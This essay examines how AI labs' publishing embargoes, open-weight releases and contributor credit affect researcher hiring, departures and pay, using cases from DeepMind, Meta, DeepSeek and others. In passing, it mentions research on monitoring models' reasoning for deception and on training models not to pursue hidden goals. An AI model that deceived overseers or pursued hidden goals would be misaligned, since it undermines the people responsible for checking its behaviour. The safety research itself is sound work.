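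Staff mostly attributed the departures to other causes. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people left because of cash offers from rivals, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. They did not list publishing. In Nolan's article two weeks earlier, employees gave similar reasons and added burnout, with one engineer describing 60-hour weeks. The two groups may overlap, and a handful of people who agreed to talk to a reporter cannot represent thousands of colleagues. Still, if the embargo had been the main cause, at least some of them would probably have mentioned it.

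One part of Zeki's data fits better with the idea that the embargo drove researchers away. Language-model specialists were overrepresented among the people leaving DeepMind, while the lab strengthened its position in robotics and in machine learning for science. The embargo applied to generative AI, so it should have affected language-model specialists most. But rivals also wanted these specialists most, and would have made them the largest offers even if DeepMind had published everything.

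### Comparisons that could isolate the rules

DeepMind could separate some of these causes using its own personnel records. It would first compare departures from teams covered by the embargo with departures from other teams, before and after the change. It would also need the same comparison at labs whose rules did not change in that period, to account for rivals' offers. The departure rates in the table are invented.

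| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, generative AI | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| DeepMind, other research | 7% | 9% | +2 points |
| Other labs, generative AI | 8% | 13% | +5 points |
| Other labs, other research | 7% | 8% | +1 point |

Departures from DeepMind's generative AI teams rose by six points more than departures from its other teams. At the other labs the corresponding gap was four points, which reflects the hotter market for these specialists. The remaining effect is:

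(8 − 2) − (5 − 1) = 2 percentage points

In a simple before-and-after comparison, all eight points would have seemed to come from the rules. Even the remaining two could come from the shift towards Gemini, which affected the same teams. One way to remove that influence is to look only at people who worked on language models before 2023 and kept doing so, because their subject stayed the same when the rules changed.

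Another test would compare researchers on the same team whose papers DeepMind delayed with those whose papers it released. Reviewers presumably delay the most valuable papers, and researchers who write valuable papers get better offers from rivals, so those whose papers they delay might leave more often even if they didn't mind the delay. Comparing only researchers whose papers reviewers found hard to decide on would reduce this problem.

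Departure dates would also help. Authors who publish to build a reputation may wait for the paper to appear before they look for another job, while those who object to secrecy on principle have no reason to wait. An embargo could then reduce departures among the first group for six months and increase them afterwards. Counting departures for only a few months could therefore make the embargo appear to have improved retention.

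A single lab may not have delayed the papers of enough researchers for a study to detect a moderate effect on departures. To reliably detect a rise in yearly departures from 10% to 15%, a study would need about 700 researchers in each group. With 100 in each, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 25%. Several labs could combine their records to get a larger sample.

### LeCun's departure from Meta

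Meta's research group FAIR had been the most open of the large corporate labs. In October 2025, The Information reported that Meta had added another review before FAIR's researchers could publish, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had talked of resigning partly because of it. Meta cut jobs at FAIR the same month. In November, LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year.

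In a public argument with Elon Musk in 2024, LeCun said that research doesn't count as science unless the researcher publishes it. But when he announced he was leaving Meta, he gave a different reason for going. He was founding a company to continue his work on systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He wrote that many uses of that work lay outside Meta's business, so it could have a wider effect at an independent company. He expected Meta to be a partner.

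In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, LeCun objected to anyone telling a researcher like him what to do. He had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending heavily on them. His case is stronger evidence that publishing rules can matter than any of the named DeepMind exits, because he reportedly complained about the rules themselves before he left. But in his own account he emphasized control over research direction much more than publishing rules, and Meta changed both within a few months.

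### A resignation over publishing limits at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for very capable AI, gave publishing limits as one reason for resigning in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be more independent and planned to work in the non-profit sector.

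Brundage did not move to another closed lab, which fits his explanation for leaving. But he worked on policy, and companies review policy papers mainly for possible damage to their reputation, while their main concern with papers on training methods is what rivals could copy. Someone who trains models might have stayed despite having the same objection, because they would have needed a frontier lab's computing power more than he did.

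### Apple's decision to allow papers

Apple had long kept its AI research secret, but in December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, its director of AI research, told an audience at the NeurIPS conference that staff could now publish. Apple's first paper under the new policy appeared within weeks, with named authors, and described a way to make computer-generated training images more realistic. In 2017 the company started an online machine learning journal, where it credited some early articles only to groups such as the "Siri Team", so those articles helped Apple's reputation more than any individual's.

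Commentators widely saw the change as an attempt to compete with Google and Facebook for academics. Apple later recruited well-known researchers, including Ian Goodfellow, who came from Google in 2019. By then it had also put a former Google executive, John Giannandrea, in charge of AI, so it is impossible to tell how much permission to publish helped with recruiting. It may have helped attract Goodfellow, but he left in 2022 over Apple's demand that staff return to the office.

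The theory of compensating differentials suggests that pay would be a better measure of the new policy's value to researchers than famous recruits. If researchers valued the policy, Apple should have been able to hire people of the same ability for less money than before, relative to rivals whose rules stayed the same. Outsiders could check this only if Apple released its records of job offers from before and after December 2016.

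### What labs let researchers publish

All the main labs publish some research, and most decide what to withhold based on how much a paper would help a rival. DeepMind's embargo covers only some generative AI papers. Its staff can also sign essays on the DeepMind Institute website, where the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for deception. Such an essay publicizes researchers' names and views but doesn't show how well they can train a model.

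Google's other research division, Google Research, still describes some technical methods. Its review of 2025 names a technique for generating model answers more efficiently and LAVA, an algorithm for scheduling work in data centres. The division also released a benchmark of factual accuracy with DeepMind. An engineer who worked on LAVA can therefore point to a public method, while a colleague who improved Gemini's training may have nothing similar to show.

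*Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement from Anthropic, says that the company generally does not publish work on making models more capable because it does not want to speed up progress in AI. A year later, Anthropic gave Albergotti a competitive reason for the same policy. A recruit who shares the safety concern might see secrecy as part of the mission and not ask for extra pay, while one who sees only a commercial motive might want compensation. Both times, Anthropic promised openness about safety research, so a researcher's right to publish there depends heavily on the team.

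OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. It has continued to publish safety work, including a 2025 study with the evaluator Apollo Research on training models not to pursue hidden goals. Brundage's complaint suggests that even research that reveals no technical secrets can be hard to publish if it touches on the company's reputation.

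Smaller companies have found compromises that protect their products and still give researchers some credit. In 2024 Hemmadi described how the software company ServiceNow replaced private data with public data in its papers and sometimes applied for patents before publishing. It was less likely to publish on technology it was then building into products. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, released a multilingual model and its training data but withheld some of the data and performance improvements used in its commercial models. Researchers who mainly want recognition could accept such terms more easily than a ban on publishing, because their names still appear on work that outsiders can check.

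## Public and open-weight models as a reason to join

Several lab leaders have said that releasing a model's weights helps them hire. Researchers may well enjoy seeing other people build on their work, and a public model gives them something to show future employers. But these leaders don't say how many recruits they gained by releasing weights, and the two labs that grew fastest in Zeki's data, Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their main models private. Open release probably attracts some people, but other advantages can easily outweigh it.

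### What lab leaders and researchers say

On an earnings call in February 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that open software helps Meta recruit because "people want to work on open systems that will be widely adopted" (Meta, 2024). He also expected open software to become an industry standard, which would make outside innovations easier to build into Meta's products. He thought Meta would give up little, because its main advantages were its data and products. Zuckerberg was explaining to shareholders why Meta gave away something expensive, so he had a reason to mention every possible benefit.

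Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, made a similar argument in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Asked how DeepSeek could protect innovations it gave away, Liang said that secrecy protects a company only for a while and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. For technical people, he said, "having others follow your innovation gives a great sense of accomplishment". He described open source as more of a cultural choice than a commercial one. But when the interviewer asked how DeepSeek remained the top choice for people working on language models, Liang said it was because the company tackled the hardest problems, and he didn't mention open release.

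Nathan Lambert worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In the October 2024 Interconnects essay *Why I build open language models*, he appealed directly to people who had trained leading models, telling them that "waiting for options to vest at big tech is too slow" and that they could make more difference where the results were open. A small handful of people did most of the work on Ai2's OLMo models, so one experienced recruit could matter a lot. Lambert admitted that Ai2 could easily use ten times as much computing power.

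Ai2 still recruits this way. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) ends by inviting readers who share its aims to look at Ai2's job openings. Ai2 releases training data, code and intermediate versions of its models as well as the weights, and it tells applicants that it doesn't aim to make a profit. Someone who joins may want to work in the open, to avoid working for a company, or both.

### How a public model could attract staff

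One attraction of working on public models is the pride of seeing them widely used. Alibaba's Qwen models have had 3 billion downloads, and outsiders have made 300,000 models from them, according to Zimubang's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). Few academic papers reach so many people. Download counts overstate the audience, though, because one company's computers may download the same model many times. The audience also depends on more than a model's quality. Lambert observes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that developers adopt Western open-weight models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance.

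Researchers may also want outside feedback, and open weights let outsiders test a model in ways that a closed model does not allow. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, identified 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed access to a model's weights. They sorted the uses of models into eight types and found that five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Researchers who used closed models almost always just sent them prompts and studied the answers.

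Ai2's full releases allow even closer checks. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the training data and intermediate versions of Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. A scientist who wants to know whether a method works might value that scrutiny. Ai2 can also see which outsiders do good work with its models and might be worth hiring.

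A public model can also serve as a record of work that researchers can take with them when they leave, which matters to people with the career concerns described earlier. In a comment on Lambert's essay, a reader who had worked at Google and Meta put average tenure at Meta at under two years and argued that people work harder on projects they can still use after they leave. The reader's example was PyTorch, Meta's programming tool for AI. Meta handed control of it to an independent foundation shortly before some leading members of the PyTorch team left to start a company, Fireworks. The reader suspected that engineers inside Meta had pushed for open releases partly for their own benefit. This is one former employee's interpretation, but it suggests that staff can demand openness as well as be offered it by managers.

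A public model is a less useful record of a researcher's work if the lab doesn't name individuals. Meta named 14 authors on its first Llama paper in 2023, but published its October 2026 announcement of an open model under the name "Meta Superintelligence Labs". Engineers on the newer model can point to its quality but have less public proof that they helped build it. Some important work stays hidden even at an open lab. In an unofficial transcript of a 2026 investor meeting, which The Low Down translated, Liang says half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data. He has not confirmed the recording.

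Finally, an open model can train future recruits. Nearly 90% of the papers in Miller and colleagues' sample had authors at academic institutions. A doctoral student who has spent two years modifying Llama could start work at Meta with less training. But a lab that releases weights also helps train people whom its rivals can hire. The journalist who interviewed Liang in 2024 said that most Chinese companies copied Llama's design to build applications, and Anthropic's research fellows work mainly with openly available models.

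### Open weights and famous closed products

A closed product can provide some of the same attractions. An engineer who worked on ChatGPT can tell almost anyone what they did.

| Attraction | Open-weight model | Famous closed product |
|---|---|---|
| Pride in wide use | Others run the model and build new ones from it | Often a much larger general audience |
| Outside feedback | Outsiders can examine and change the model | Users report faults, and researchers test its answers |
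| Portable record | Outsiders can verify the model's quality, but need names to credit individuals | Outsiders can judge the product, but not the method behind it |
| Recruits who know the tools | Students learn to modify and train models | Programmers learn to use the product |

The clearest disadvantage of a closed product is that outsiders can't learn how it works or take it over when its maker loses interest. This matters more to researchers who want to contribute to science or keep using the model in a later job than to those who want to work on the best model available. Jackson suggests that researchers consider the quality of a lab's models when they decide whether to move, and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's boast that each Claude model was substantially better at coding than the last.

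OpenAI's history suggests that a lab can grow without open weights. According to Jackson, the company released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. Its staff grew about twelvefold between early 2023 and March 2026, and for most of that time it had no recent open-weight model to show applicants.

### Meta's partial return to openness

Meta now releases some models and keeps its best ones closed. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, under a permissive licence, as Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model*. A month later it would not say whether it would release the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In October it released an 816-billion-parameter model built for coding and agentic work, according to Meta's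 *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a version of the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, days before releasing Muse Spark Open, but did not release Muse Wonder's weights. A researcher who wants to work on Meta's most capable model would therefore work on a closed one, though Meta might open it later.

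The licence for Muse Spark Open also limits its value as work that researchers can take with them when they leave. Companies that use the model in products must display "Built with Muse", and those with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. A former employee could build a small start-up on the model but would have to negotiate with Meta if revenue passed that threshold.

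Researchers who join a lab for its openness also need to believe that the openness will last. In 2024 Lambert warned that Meta might stop releasing models at any time. By then Zuckerberg had told investors that openness was a long-standing strategy, yet two years later Meta would not commit to releasing a single model openly. Yann LeCun, its best-known advocate of open research, has also left. An applicant might reasonably trust Meta's promises less than those of Ai2, which exists to do open research.

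### Departures from DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek has been more consistent. Liang said in 2024 that the company would not turn to closed source. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, from August 2026, reports that DeepSeek has released every model under the permissive MIT licence since R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025.

Some of DeepSeek's well-known researchers left despite its openness. *DeepSeek无人创业* (Feng, 2026) names four who found new jobs between November 2025 and April 2026. Luo Fuli went to run Xiaomi's MiMo lab, Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent, Ruan Chong became chief scientist of a self-driving company, and Guo Daya joined ByteDance. Feng adds that the departure rate among core researchers was not high, judging by the contributor lists on DeepSeek's papers.

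Money seems to explain the timing better than openness does. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026), large companies began targeting DeepSeek's core technical staff in the second half of 2025, with pay packages for a single researcher reaching tens of millions of yuan or even more than 100 million (about $15 million). DeepSeek had no mature stock option system to respond with. It then raised outside money and gave options to important and long-serving staff. Feng has heard of few departures since.

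DeepSeek's release policy stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why departures rose and then fell. The options may not fully explain the fall either. Liang told investors that losing the team's stability was the greatest risk, and Feng suggests that DeepSeek's many prominent backers now have good reason not to poach from it.

Early DeepSeek recruits may also have joined for reasons that had little to do with open models. In China Newsweek's *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026), former research intern Chi Yu says he chose the company in July 2023, before it was famous, because he wanted to work towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) and help build a large model from scratch. He led the early work on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning software. He recalls that the company offered a lot of autonomy, a lot of computing power per person and higher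 pay than many competitors. He does not mention open release in this account, though one intern cannot represent everyone DeepSeek hired.

Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical leader, left in March 2026, even though the team's models had a huge following. Yang (2026), in *传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职*, attributes his exit to a dispute over plans to split up the model team. Qwen then had no permanent head for about six months. Alibaba chose Liu Dayiheng in September, after several reorganisations, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Lin called Qwen "beloved" in his farewell message, so he may have been proud of the models but found the reorganisation intolerable.

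Rumours make it hard to tell how many others followed. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reports that in late November Alibaba denied that Zhou Hao, who leads Qwen's post-training, had left, and said it would sue the online publisher that reported his departure. A count based on Chinese press reports could therefore include people who have not left.

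### Whether visibility helps rivals poach

Rivals can use the same public work that attracts recruits to identify researchers to hire. This weakens Liang's argument that DeepSeek loses nothing through open source because its real advantage is its people. Rivals can hire those people, and DeepSeek's papers list their names. Liang may be aware of the problem. ChinaTalk notes that he avoids glorifying individual researchers and describes his staff as "regular people" who succeed through teamwork.

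A lab could therefore become better at recruiting and still grow more slowly. Suppose a closed lab hires 200 technical staff a year and loses 100. If opening its models raised hiring to 240 and departures to 150, it would add 90 people a year instead of 100. Openness would help this lab recruit, as Zuckerberg claims it helps Meta, but his claim doesn't cover departures.

The authors of two famous papers seem to show how large those losses can be. Three of the 14 Llama authors were still at Meta about 2.5 years after their paper appeared, and 16 of the 29 AlphaFold2 authors were still at DeepMind after about 5.1 years. The yearly losses mentioned earlier come from this formula:

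yearly loss = 1 − (authors remaining / authors counted)^(1 / years)

- Llama: 1 − (3/14)^(1/2.5) = 46%
- AlphaFold2: 1 − (16/29)^(1/5.1) = 11%

DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and parameters too, so these rates do not compare an open model with a closed one. The teams also worked in different fields, language models and biology, and rivals were bidding much harder for people who could train language models. Meta changed its research priorities and cut jobs during the period, so some of the Llama authors might have left even if nobody outside the company had heard of them.

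People also tend to cite the Llama team because so many of its members left. SignalFire's figures imply that Meta as a whole lost about 20% of its recruits a year. At that rate, about eight of the 14 authors would have remained. If each person decided independently, a team of 14 would shrink to three or fewer by chance less than 1% of the time. But a group of 100 such teams would have about an even chance of including at least one that shrank that much. Meta's researchers write hundreds of papers, so somebody looking for a dramatic example could probably find one.

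Colleagues don't decide independently either. Two of the Llama authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left in 2023 to co-found Mistral AI, and several co-authors joined them there. One decision to start a company can account for several departures. Mistral also releases open weights, so its founders may have wanted to keep working on open models while owning a share of the business. Llama's fame presumably helped them raise money, but the author count doesn't measure how much.

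A fairer test would compare the Llama authors with Meta researchers of similar experience who worked on language models but had not signed a famous paper. If the Llama authors left much faster than these peers after the paper appeared, but not before, visibility would be a likely cause. Meta could then check whether its later practice of crediting a whole group reduced outside offers.

### The growth of closed labs

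The argument that open models help labs recruit does not fit well with which labs gained the most staff. In Zeki's data, Anthropic and OpenAI both hired more people per departure in 2025 than Meta, the best-known American source of open weights. Some companies with more open models did well in particular regions. Mistral gained hiring share in Europe, and Nolan reports that Japan's Sakana AI and India's Sarvam AI, which have both released open models, are gaining in the Asia-Pacific region. ByteDance, which has mostly kept its main models closed, is also gaining there.

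Supporters of open release can reasonably reply that Anthropic and OpenAI had other advantages, including leading models, popular products and shares that were rising in value. If every candidate valued openness at $100,000 a year, a closed lab that offered $500,000 more would still win all of them. Its success would show that a lab can recruit well without open weights, but not that candidates don't care about them. The same reasoning weakens the evidence from successful open labs, since DeepSeek also offered its early staff good pay, interesting problems and plenty of computing power.

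Meta is now well placed to measure the effect because it builds both open and closed models. It could offer similar candidates the same pay and computing power to work on one or the other, and record how many accept. It could also mention its open releases in a random half of its recruiting messages. To reliably detect a rise in the reply rate from 10% to 13%, it would need to send about 1,800 messages of each kind. That is feasible for engineers in general, but there may not be that many people who have trained a frontier model.

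## How engineering hidden behind an API is credited and rewarded

Customers who use a model through an API see its answers, price and failure rate, but not the engineering that determines them. Studies of ordinary programmers suggest that a good reputation among informed peers raises pay, and that productive people move to larger employers once outsiders can see how much they do. None of these studies covers frontier labs. Rival labs have an extra reason to hire the engineers who do this hidden work, because those engineers know things that no paper explains.

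### The work customers don't see

Data engineers collect text, remove duplicates and filter out poor material before training starts. Other engineers write the software that splits a model across thousands of chips and restarts the job when one breaks. Once the model is ready, serving engineers try to make it answer quickly, cheaply and without interruption.

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes this work in unusual detail. During 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those interruptions, and the other 419 came about once every three hours. Its engineers had automated recovery so well that only three interruptions needed significant manual work. Most labs do not publish such figures, so an outsider can't tell whether those labs' engineers did better or worse.

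### A change that halves the cost of serving

When a model generates an answer, the chip repeatedly fetches the model's weights from memory. This takes much of the time, but requests handled together can share each fetch. If an engineer halves the memory needed to store each conversation, twice as many requests fit on a chip, and each answer costs roughly half as much. A lab that spent $500 million a year on serving would save about $250 million.

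The colleague who reviews the code understands the method. The rest of the serving team sees on its charts that the cost per answer has fallen. The people who allocate chips soon have spare ones and give some to researchers for experiments. Senior managers see a better profit margin, but they may hear the engineer's name only if someone on the team mentions it.

When engineers cut the cost of running a model behind an API, customers may get a lower price or higher usage limits, or notice nothing if the lab keeps the saving. Rivals who see a price cut can't tell whether the lab found a better method, switched to a smaller model, bought cheaper chips or accepted a loss.

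In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% and said it had optimised the software that served it, but it did not name the engineers or explain the method. A few months earlier, DeepSeek had released several of its internal tools and described its serving system, which it estimated could in theory earn about 6.5 times what its chips cost to rent. An engineer who wrote one of those tools can show the code to any future employer.

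### Former colleagues, interviews and tests

An engineer without papers can still have a strong reputation among colleagues, who may recommend them after moving to other companies. In July 2025 OpenAI hired Uday Ruddarraju and Mike Dalton from xAI, where they had helped build Colossus, one of the world's largest AI computing clusters. According to Wired, both had also worked at Robinhood, a share-trading company. Recruitment through former colleagues favours engineers whose teammates have moved to rivals over equally good engineers whose teammates have stayed.

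Employers can also test applicants directly. Since early 2024 Anthropic has asked applicants for performance engineering jobs to speed up a program on a simulated AI chip. By January 2026 more than 1,000 people had completed the test and dozens of them worked at the company, according to Tristan Hume, who designed it. Hume had to keep redesigning it because new Claude models did as well as the applicants. Such a test lets unknown engineers show their skill without revealing a former employer's secrets, but a few hours of work can't show whether someone could keep a large cluster running for months. Some start-ups pay applicants for a trial of several days, which shows more but is hard to fit around an existing job.

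Public code can sometimes replace a technical interview. OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, interviewed a developer who got a programming job without one because the employer could see his work on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. An engineer who has spent five years on a lab's private systems may have an almost empty public profile.

### Contributor lists

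Labs can credit engineers by name without explaining what they built. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 transformer paper, has a footnote on what each of its eight authors did, which credits Llion Jones with the initial code and efficient inference (running a trained model). OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the method but listed about 280 people under headings such as "hardware correctness", "inference infrastructure" and "training run babysitting". DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model lists about 200 people, including data annotators, and marks those who have left.

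Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors. The first letters of the first 43 given names spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash", so those names are not listed in order of contribution.

| Publication | People named | What it shows about each person |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper, 2017 | 8 | Individual contribution |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | About 280 | Area of work, and sometimes a leading role |
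| DeepSeek-V3 report, 2024 | About 200 | Broad type of work, and whether the person has left |
| Gemini 2.5 report, 2025 | More than 3,000 | Little beyond having contributed |

Grouping contributors under headings can substantially raise what rivals offer them. Suppose a rival would pay $1.2 million a year for an engineer who was crucial to a model and $500,000 for an ordinary member of the team. If 30 of the 300 people on an unsorted list were crucial, each has a 10% chance of being crucial, and the rival should offer about $570,000. If the list has a serving section that names 15 people, five of whom were crucial, the chance for each of them is one in three and the offer rises to about $733,000. The ordinary engineers in that section also benefit, until the rival interviews them and learns how much they know.

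Decades earlier, particle physicists also had to decide how to credit engineers. A 1988 rule quoted in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, from the SLD experiment at Stanford, made every physicist in the group an author of its physics papers but included engineers only on the first. Engineers fared better on OpenAI's GPT-4 list, which credited them alongside the researchers.

### Pay and rank in open-source projects

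The longest-running evidence on what visible engineering is worth comes from Apache, whose volunteers wrote the software behind most websites around 2000. *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) used the project's ranks to separate the amount of work people did from the recognition they got for it. Most contributors could only submit changes for someone else to add. Apache promoted those whose work was significant and consistent to "committer", which allowed them to change the code themselves.

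Hann and colleagues found 1,348 contributors in the project's records and received survey answers from 325. They analysed the 137 who worked in the United States in 2000 and reported their pay. The number of changes a programmer contributed in 1999 made no clear difference to their pay in 2000. Committers and people of higher rank earned about 29% more than others with similar education, experience and employers. This premium was larger than the 20% to 22% for a doctorate, which none of the people with these ranks had.

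The 29% figure is based on few people, since 93 of the 137 programmers started contributing in 2000 or later and at most 44 could have held a rank in 1999. The survey also left out stock options, partly because some people at start-ups were not allowed to disclose how many they had. Leaving out stock options at a frontier lab would omit much of an engineer's pay.

Later work found smaller premiums. The follow-up to 2002 mentioned earlier put them at 13% to 27%, depending on rank. *All Are Not Equal* (Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, 2013) followed programmers for six years and found a premium of at most 18%. People who managed open-source projects earned a further premium if their paid job was in IT management, so employers seem to have valued open-source experience more when it matched the job.

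As with the earlier figures, part of each premium may reflect ability that employers would have noticed anyway. Frontier labs also rank their engineers, in a sense, when they decide whom to trust with changes to a training run, but they keep those decisions private, and shared job titles help hide them.

### What happened when GitHub revealed private work

A change at GitHub provides better evidence on hidden work. Before 19 May 2016, a programmer's profile counted only contributions to public projects. GitHub then let users add the number of their contributions to private projects, most of which belonged to their employers. Outsiders could see how much someone had done, but not the code or its purpose.

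*Big Data and Bigger Firms* (Gupta, Nishesh and Simintzi, 2025) matched GitHub records to the LinkedIn histories of about 300,000 people at 36,000 American companies. It estimated each person's productivity from their private contributions before the change, adjusting for differences between employers. After the change, people whose productivity was one standard deviation higher became 5.2% more likely to move to a company with over 1,000 employees. If 2% of programmers would otherwise have made such a move in a given period, this increase would raise the share to about 2.1%.

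The effect is small, but the study design is strong. The rate at which more productive programmers moved to large companies was not rising in the two years before the change, and the effect lasted for at least three years after it. Gupta and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the test with information that employers could already see, such as public contributions and publication records. The change helped productive people with less experience, less schooling or a degree from a less prestigious university, who presumably had few other ways to prove their ability. It helped less where courts enforced non-competes more strictly.

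Employers reacted much as the theory of hidden staff predicts. Large companies kept their productive programmers by promoting them, while small companies lost theirs, often to more senior or better-paid jobs. The small companies with the most productive staff grew more slowly afterwards. A frontier lab that made its engineers' work easier to see might therefore have to pay them more or lose more of them.

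GitHub's change also shows that an employer can reveal something about individuals without revealing its methods. A lab could publish who led each part of its serving system without explaining how the system works. Simply counting contributions would be a poor choice for a lab today, because an engineer can produce a lot of code with AI agents. It would also undervalue the engineer in the serving example, whose $250 million saving might have taken only a few hundred lines of code.

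### Public coding before a job move

Programmers seem to believe that visible work helps them find jobs. *Career Concerns As Public Good* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024) studied about 22,900 GitHub users who had moved to a new place, around a third of whom had also changed jobs. During the period when they were probably looking for work, the job changers did about 12% more public coding than those who moved for other reasons. They favoured well-paid programming languages, but other programmers used the resulting projects less.

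Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck found no such increase among people about to join big technology companies. These companies may rely more on their own interviews, or their recruits may already have had good records. The study measures what applicants did, so it doesn't show whether the extra coding got anyone hired. But it suggests that a public profile matters less for jobs at the kind of employer that also runs frontier labs.

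### Why advertised salaries don't settle the question

Job advertisements may not show how the pay of infrastructure engineers differs from that of research scientists. California requires most employers to state a salary range, but they can leave out bonuses and shares. If a lab advertised both jobs at $300,000 to $500,000, then gave the scientist shares worth $1 million a year and the engineer shares worth $400,000, the advertisements would not show the $600,000 difference.

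Overlapping job titles also make pay hard to compare, because the salary range for a post such as Anthropic's Tokens job would cover both engineers and scientists. A useful comparison would need total pay for people with similar experience, grouped by the work they do, and only the labs have those records.

### When the company or the model is the author

In 2026 labs began to publish major results with no employee named as an author. In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper's only listed author was "OpenAI". The blog Computational Complexity had earlier named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, according to its post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved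 the result and that nobody should single out the people at the end of the process.

Bubeck's objection is partly a defence of hidden engineering, because naming only the people who prompted the model would have left out everyone who built the systems that trained it. But a company byline gives those engineers no public credit either. Computational Complexity suggests a better precedent in the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson. Its byline reads "ATLAS Collaboration", but it lists nearly 3,000 authors at the end. Readers would learn little about each engineer from such a long list, but it would at least prove that each had taken part.

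Anthropic soon announced its own disproof of the conjecture, and a reader of Computational Complexity observed that this one had Claude as an author. Individuals can still become famous for such results, though the engineers who kept Claude's training run going did not get a comparable audience. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Hammersley notes in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* that the post had over 39 million views within about a week. In August, Alpöge announced another result, about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Quanta Magazine says he used Claude to write the paper, which is nearly 100 pages long.

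A lab may have several reasons to leave out names. A reader of the blog suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity before selling shares. Rivals also learn less about whom to hire from a company byline, although there is no evidence that OpenAI chose it for that reason. A company byline also directs blame to the company. In August, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026) reported complaints about how OpenAI had released ten more results.

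Mathematicians have objected to naming a model as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, affirms that authors are human. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends this as a political position and notes that OpenAI said a technology company could not answer such questions alone. The declaration would rule out crediting Claude as an author, but it does not settle which of the thousands of people who worked on Claude should get the credit.

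AI-written papers may also make a publication record less useful to researchers. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. An employer who reads such a paper can't easily tell what its author could do alone. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that universities rely less on papers when they hire and more on talks, discussion and collaborative work. Infrastructure engineers already get jobs in roughly this way, so their lack of papers may matter less than it used to.

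### Undervalued or scarce

The GitHub study supports the view that hidden work is undervalued. Productive programmers moved to better jobs after outsiders learned how much they did, which suggests that employers had overlooked some of them. Under Milgrom and Oster's invisibility hypothesis, we would expect the same at labs, especially for people without famous degrees or well-connected colleagues.

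Secrecy can also make an engineer more valuable. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that engineers who make software more efficient are in greater demand because they save labs large sums on computing power. Few people could build leading models in 2023, and training more would take years. Vipra and Korinek also expected growing secrecy to make it harder for competitors to copy the leaders' technology. They offer no pay data, but their reasoning fits the serving example. A rival that also spends $500 million a year on serving would save about $125 million by getting the same improvement six months sooner. The rival's own engineers could use the method if it were published, but if it is secret, the rival may have to hire someone who can develop something similar.

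The engineer may not receive much of that $125 million. The rival first has to find out who did the work. Several teammates probably understand it too, so the rival can negotiate with more than one person. Trade-secret law also bars people from taking confidential designs to a new job, though they can take their general skills.

Scarcity therefore probably raises pay most for engineers whom rival labs already know about, while equally skilled colleagues without contacts at those labs earn less than they could. If so, pay should vary more among equally able infrastructure engineers than among researchers whose work is public. Average pay for each job would hide this difference, and no lab has published the individual figures needed to check it.

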